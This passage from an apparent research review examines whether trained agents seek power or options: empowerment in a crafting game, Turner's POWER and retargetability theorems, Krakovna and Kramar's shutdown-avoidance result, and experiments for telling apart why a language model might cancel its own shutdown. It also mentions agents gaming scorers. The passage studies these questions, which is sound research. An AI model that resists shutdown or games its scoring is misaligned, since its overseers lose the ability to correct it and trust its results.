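where E(i) is the empowerment of element i. Only about 1.3 percent of combinations work, so the first factor matters a great deal. Suppose one combination has a 90 percent chance of working and leads to an element worth 10, while another has a 5 percent chance and leads to one worth 83. The first scores 9 and the second about 4. A player who simply knew which things go together would favour the first, and would appear to care about empowerment. The scores also change during play. They rise for elements that have just produced something new and fall for elements that have just failed, so a player who sticks with what works will also appear to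 seek empowerment.

The task itself also rewards having options. Players are told to discover as many elements as possible, and an element that combines with many others helps them do that. A good player would need to give empowerment the weight that o1 gave it, so the game can't show whether o1 would still do so if new elements no longer counted toward the goal.

Pan and colleagues also analyzed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses this activity as many separate units, only a few of which are active at a time. In each layer, they searched for the unit that correlated most strongly with each quantity. The strongest correlation with how rarely the model had used an element was 0.73, in layer 2 of 80, and the strongest correlation with empowerment was 0.55, in layer 72. The units that best predicted the model's choice were in layer 1.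 Pan and colleagues conclude that the model settles on a choice before it has processed empowerment.

This would be a trained network that represents something like empowerment but hardly pursues it. The evidence for the timing is indirect. Activity in the first layers mostly reflects the words in the prompt, including how often each element appears in the history, and could predict a choice that the network makes later. A unit with a correlation of 0.55 could also track something related, such as how general a concept is.

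To test whether the best-matching units affected the model's behavior, the researchers switched them off. The model's choices followed empowerment less when the empowerment unit was off, and its performance collapsed without the other unit. The first result is somewhat puzzling because the regression had found that empowerment had little influence on the model's choices. Strengthening units instead didn't significantly improve the model's play.

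## Whether trained policies keep options open when the task does not pay for it

The measures count every option in an agent's environment, but a trained network can use only the options it has learned to reach. A state that the measures rank above another may therefore give the network less power.

### Options the agent cannot find

Turner and colleagues show this with an environment that has five terminal states, two of which are almost impossible to find. In the office building, the robot could be choosing between two corridors. The left one leads to two open rooms. The right one leads to an open storeroom and two vaults, each of which opens with only one of 10 to the power of ten billion possible codes. The robot stays wherever it ends up.

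An optimal policy always includes the correct codes, so with uniform rewards and γ near 1, the right corridor has a POWER of 3/4 (the best of three rooms) and the left corridor has 2/3. But a robot that learns by trial and error soon finds the three open rooms and will almost never find a code. In the right corridor it can only reach the storeroom, which is worth 1/2 on average.

Their variant of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows for each reward (called pol), captures this:

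POWER_pol(s) = E[(1 − γ) V_pol(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, V_pol(s′) is the discounted reward from following the known policy from there, and the average is over the reward functions, the agent's action and any randomness in the outcome. The value at γ = 1 is defined as the limit. If pol is always optimal, this is ordinary POWER.

| What the robot knows | Left corridor | Right corridor |
|---|---|---|
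| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The open rooms | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| The open rooms and one code | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Everything | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The row with one code is an addition to their example. The ranking of the corridors reverses as the robot learns, although nothing in the building changes. An observer who computed ordinary POWER from the floor plan and saw the robot turn left would wrongly conclude that it avoids options, because the robot is choosing the corridor with more options it can use. A fair test of whether a network seeks options therefore has to count the options it knows how to use.

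### Training that developers can point at different outcomes

The permutation theorems about "most" rewards concern optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that optimality isn't necessary. Its result covers any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if every setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two settings that lead to A share any of these. Among all the rearrangements of a given setting, at least n times as many then lead to B as to A.

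Suppose Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. An agent that maximises utility chooses death. Swapping the 10 with either of the other numbers makes it choose a fruit, so twice as many rearrangements lead it to survive as to die. This also settles a question from the earlier paper by showing that more swaps guarantee a proportionally stronger tendency.

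The condition is broad enough to cover an agent that picks an outcome at random, and even a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only for 1. It excludes a procedure that chooses death whatever its setting. Since a rule with no goals can satisfy the condition, we can't infer from it why an agent keeps its options open.

The theorem's predictions also depend on whether the setting controls rewards for moves or for later outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player can start by going up, down, left or right, or by jumping. Suppose every move except down were fatal. If the procedure assigns rewards to moves and picks the best one, at least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards favour a fatal move as favour going down, so the theorem predicts death. If the procedure assigns rewards to later outcomes, most rearrangements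 favour going down because survival makes many more outcomes possible, so the theorem predicts survival.

For learned behaviour, Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward paid at the end of the game for each item the player holds, with one value each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. DQN doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room under any such reward, so rearranging the values can't make it leave. Go-Explore, an algorithm built for games where rewards are rare, can probably find most of the level and would respond to many rearrangements of the values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. They describe this analysis as semi-formal, and it relies on the known abilities of the algorithms.

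One of Turner and Tadepalli's intermediate cases shows how easily such an example can depend on the task. In it, an algorithm can explore three rooms beyond the first, so it can collect a sword as well as the key near the start. The reward is the sum of the items' values, so whenever both values are positive, an algorithm able to collect both earns more by leaving the first room than by staying with the key. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if the algorithm stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave. But an algorithm able to collect both would leave even without the swap.

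The theorem relates the retargetability of a training process to power-seeking in the policies it produces. It compares a robot trained on a hundred errands with the robots that the same training would have produced from rearranged rewards. The argument about a shared target needs a different comparison, of how that one robot behaves across its errands. The theorem's fractions also apply to the actual robot only if the developers' choice of rewards is typical of the rearrangements, so Thorstad's objection to treating goals as random applies here too. Turner and Tadepalli exclude agents whose goals match human interests, and say they don't yet see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

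### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training more directly. They allow for an agent that learns a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, as long as its behaviour in training was optimal for the goal it learned. They call the set of goals that meet this condition the *training-compatible goal set*.

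In the game CoinRun, the training levels always have a coin at the far end, so a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end of the level both fit the training data. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it never visited in training, where it can shut down or continue. Training does not constrain rewards in unvisited states, so a goal still fits the training data after those rewards are rearranged. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. Suppose that, for n of these states, the repeated visits count for more than one visit after discounting. Swapping the reward of any of them with the shutdown reward turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that opposes it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead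 the agent to avoid shutdown.

For a patient agent, nearly every state where it can stay qualifies. If the agent takes d steps to reach the state and then stays there, the discounted number of visits is γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). This exceeds 1 for states up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, and up to almost 1,400 steps away at γ = 0.996.

The proof requires rewards that are never negative, and the result can reverse without this condition. Suppose the agent can either shut down or move to a single other state and stay there, both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. Staying yields a total discounted reward of ten times that state's reward, so shutdown is better only if its own reward is more than ten times as large. Staying is therefore better for 95 percent of goals, far more than the half that the theorem guarantees. If the rewards instead lie between −1 and 0, every further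 step lowers the total, and shutdown is better for 95 percent of goals.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the goals compatible with training. The discount rate must be high, the numbers of states and actions must be finite, and no state from training may be reachable from the new state.

Under these assumptions, the result doesn't depend on what the robot trained on. If the robot can't return to any familiar state and its rewards everywhere else are random, the same share of goals opposes shutdown whether it trained on parcels, plants or all hundred errands. So the theorem could be right about shutdown without supporting the claim that varied training teaches a network to value options.

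### Turner's later cautions

Turner has since strongly criticised applying these theorems to trained networks. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (x-risk means existential risk), Turner (2024) disputes the inference from "most possible networks have this property" to "training will produce a network with this property". He borrows an example from another essay, about a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are a hundred million such problems, and almost every function that answers those 992 correctly fails on the rest. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to memorise its examples, but trained networks do learn to add.

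In a footnote, Turner calls himself something of an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" and names both of his papers on power-seeking. He writes that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning creates systems that seek to maximise reward. In his account, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and what the network ends up pursuing is a separate question. A sounder counting argument would have to estimate how many settings of a network's weights produce each kind of behaviour, which is much harder than counting functions or goals.

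The essay mainly concerns language models that developers train on text and then adjust with human feedback. It sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, and it does not argue that AI will be easy to control. But its point about counting applies equally to a robot trained on errands, and it weakens the case for using fractions such as n/(n + 1) as forecasts. The point does not affect arguments that don't count goals, such as those from inclusion, where staying on is at least as good for every goal, or from a task that arrives late, where the training objective itself contains POWER.

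Turner has made a related objection to the training-compatible goal set, using a network that guided a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five block of cells. In new mazes, the network tended to head for that corner, and it was drawn more strongly to the cheese when the cheese was near. Turner says he predicted roughly this from what training had reinforced. A random goal that fits the training data could equally well reward the bottom left corner. In a 15-by-15 maze, a randomly placed goal would fall in the top right block only one time in nine.

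The paper's defenders reply that the set can predict that the mouse avoids shutdown without predicting where it goes. A mouse that is switched off can reach neither the cheese nor the corner, whichever it wants. This is reasonable, but it replaces the random draw with a different argument. It also assumes that the network can work out that it must stay on to get the cheese, and that it uses this to choose actions. A network that had learned only to turn towards the top right would not act to avoid an off-switch it had never encountered.

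Some defenders also argue that the network doesn't need to contain a reward function, as long as it behaves as if it were maximising one. Turner replies that one can find such a function for nearly any behaviour afterwards, and that the test is whether it helps predict behaviour in advance. He adds that in earlier experiments on the same kind of network, the part that estimated values and the part that chose actions diverged. This could also be a problem for the theory of shared modes, because a pattern in a network's value estimates might never affect its behaviour.

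He still thinks the theorems describe something about agents that plan using their own utility function over their own model of the world. Whether networks trained on many tasks become such agents is an empirical question.

### What simple agents carried over from training

The mouse network's habit had nothing to do with options, since the corner gave it no more of them than other places. Other habits can increase or reduce an agent's options. The agent that kept collecting keys after most had no box to open was accumulating something that had been useful. Thorstad describes an agent that instead destroyed something useful. It trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful and learned to chop them down as fast as possible. In new environments it cut down the whole forest, which was the source of its future reward.

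Both agents continued to do what had earned reward in training. Their habits increased the stock of a resource in one case and destroyed a resource in the other, so a general tendency to keep options open explains neither habit better than reinforcement does. Preserving options would have earned the tree-chopping agent more reward, but its trained policy failed to do so. These are small agents with narrow training, and a network trained on more varied forests would presumably have learned more restraint. The only way to find out whether it had learned restraint about trees or about options in general would be to give it something other than trees to conserve.

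Thorstad argues that broad training narrows errors in how goals generalise. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys and leaving the chests closed. He adds that no known example of a wrongly generalised goal is close to the scale that arguments about catastrophe require.

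The exchanges show that the model can recognise these plans as bad, but they give little evidence of what it would do. His questions named the harmful act, the model lost nothing by refusing, and it had no means of carrying out either plan. Human writing is full of people who refuse to hurt others for research, so a model that only continued text in a familiar way would give much the same answer. For the same reason, a model's statement that it wanted to survive would be weak evidence in the other direction.

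Language models also fall outside Krakovna and Kramar's result, which assumes ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune them with a penalty for departing from the original model, which learned by predicting human text. That text can therefore influence behaviour even where the task reward does not favour any option.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a language model has to write five reports on an office computer and sees a message that the computer will shut down after the third. The model cancels the shutdown, which keeps its options open. There are at least four possible explanations for this.

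The model may have *planned for options*, predicting what it could still do later and acting to preserve that more than it needed to for the reports. It may have followed a *reinforced heuristic*, such as removing anything that interrupts a script, because this had often led to reward. It may have *imitated* human text, in which people and fictional machines resist being switched off. Or it may have *pursued the scored task*, because five reports score higher than three.

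The last explanation includes unintended ways of raising a score. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a real security incident seemed to be driven mainly by understanding how their scorer worked.

In the example, pursuit of the task is the obvious explanation, because the instructions ask for five reports and shutdown prevents two of them. An experimenter could remove this explanation by announcing that shutdown will come after the fifth report, or by telling the model that unfinished reports won't count against it. If the instructions don't make clear whether finishing the reports or allowing the shutdown takes priority, the result mostly measures how the model interprets them. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown removes that ambiguity but also gives the model a new reason to comply, so the experiment needs versions with and without it.

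The other explanations make different predictions when the setting changes:

| Change to the test | Plans for options | Reinforced heuristic | Imitation | Scored task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The option can no longer affect the score | Keeps it | Keeps it if the setting looks familiar | Keeps it if the text suggests it | Lets it go |
| The familiar cue remains, but the option is worthless for any purpose | Ignores it | Still acts on the cue | Depends on the text | Ignores it |
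| A new kind of option has no familiar cue | Keeps it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Keeps it only if it helps the score |
| The options are the same, but neutral wording replaces words like "shutdown" | No change | Little change | Weaker | No change |

For the office robot, the second change could be to fit a battery that never runs out and leave the charger in place. The third could be a door that locks behind the robot unless it leaves a wedge, which no door in training did. A robot that planned would use the wedge if it had any use for the rooms it would otherwise be locked out of, while a robot that had only learned to stop at chargers would drive on without using it.

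No single row is decisive. The predictions also assume that the agent understands the change, and a planner that doubts the statement about scoring might keep the option just in case. Running the same test before and after reinforcement learning helps separate imitation from the other explanations. A tendency already present in the model trained only on text can't come from the task rewards, while one that appears only afterwards is more likely to come from a heuristic or from pursuing the score. Agents that never learned from text, such as the mouse network, can't have picked up the behaviour by imitating text.

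Null results need similar care. If a model never cancels the shutdown in a hundred independent runs, its true rate under those conditions is probably below 3 percent. But if the behaviour appears under only one wording in twenty, a test with a single randomly chosen wording will miss it 95 percent of the time, however many runs it includes. The model must also be able to cancel the shutdown when asked. If it can't, the null result shows a lack of ability, like DQN's failure to leave the first room.

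An agent that keeps options open for their own sake does not necessarily pursue any of the formal measures. One can test this by giving a robot that already knows its task a choice between a dead end and a hub with k rooms, none of which can affect its score, and measuring how much reward it gives up to reach the hub. The robot will give up nothing if it values only its task, and will give up the same amount for two rooms as for ninety-nine if it values having options regardless of how many there are.

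If the robot pursues one of the measures, the most reward it will give up for the hub should grow with that measure as rooms are added. Going from nine rooms to ninety-nine raises the hub's advantage in POWER from 0.40 to 0.49 with uniform rewards, and its advantage in empowerment from 3.2 to 6.6 bits. A robot that pursues POWER should therefore be willing to give up about a fifth more reward, and one that pursues empowerment more than twice as much. Replacing the rooms with switches that never affected reward in training would separate the two further, because only a robot that pursues empowerment, or a version of POWER that rewards every setting of the switches, would still give up reward for the hub.
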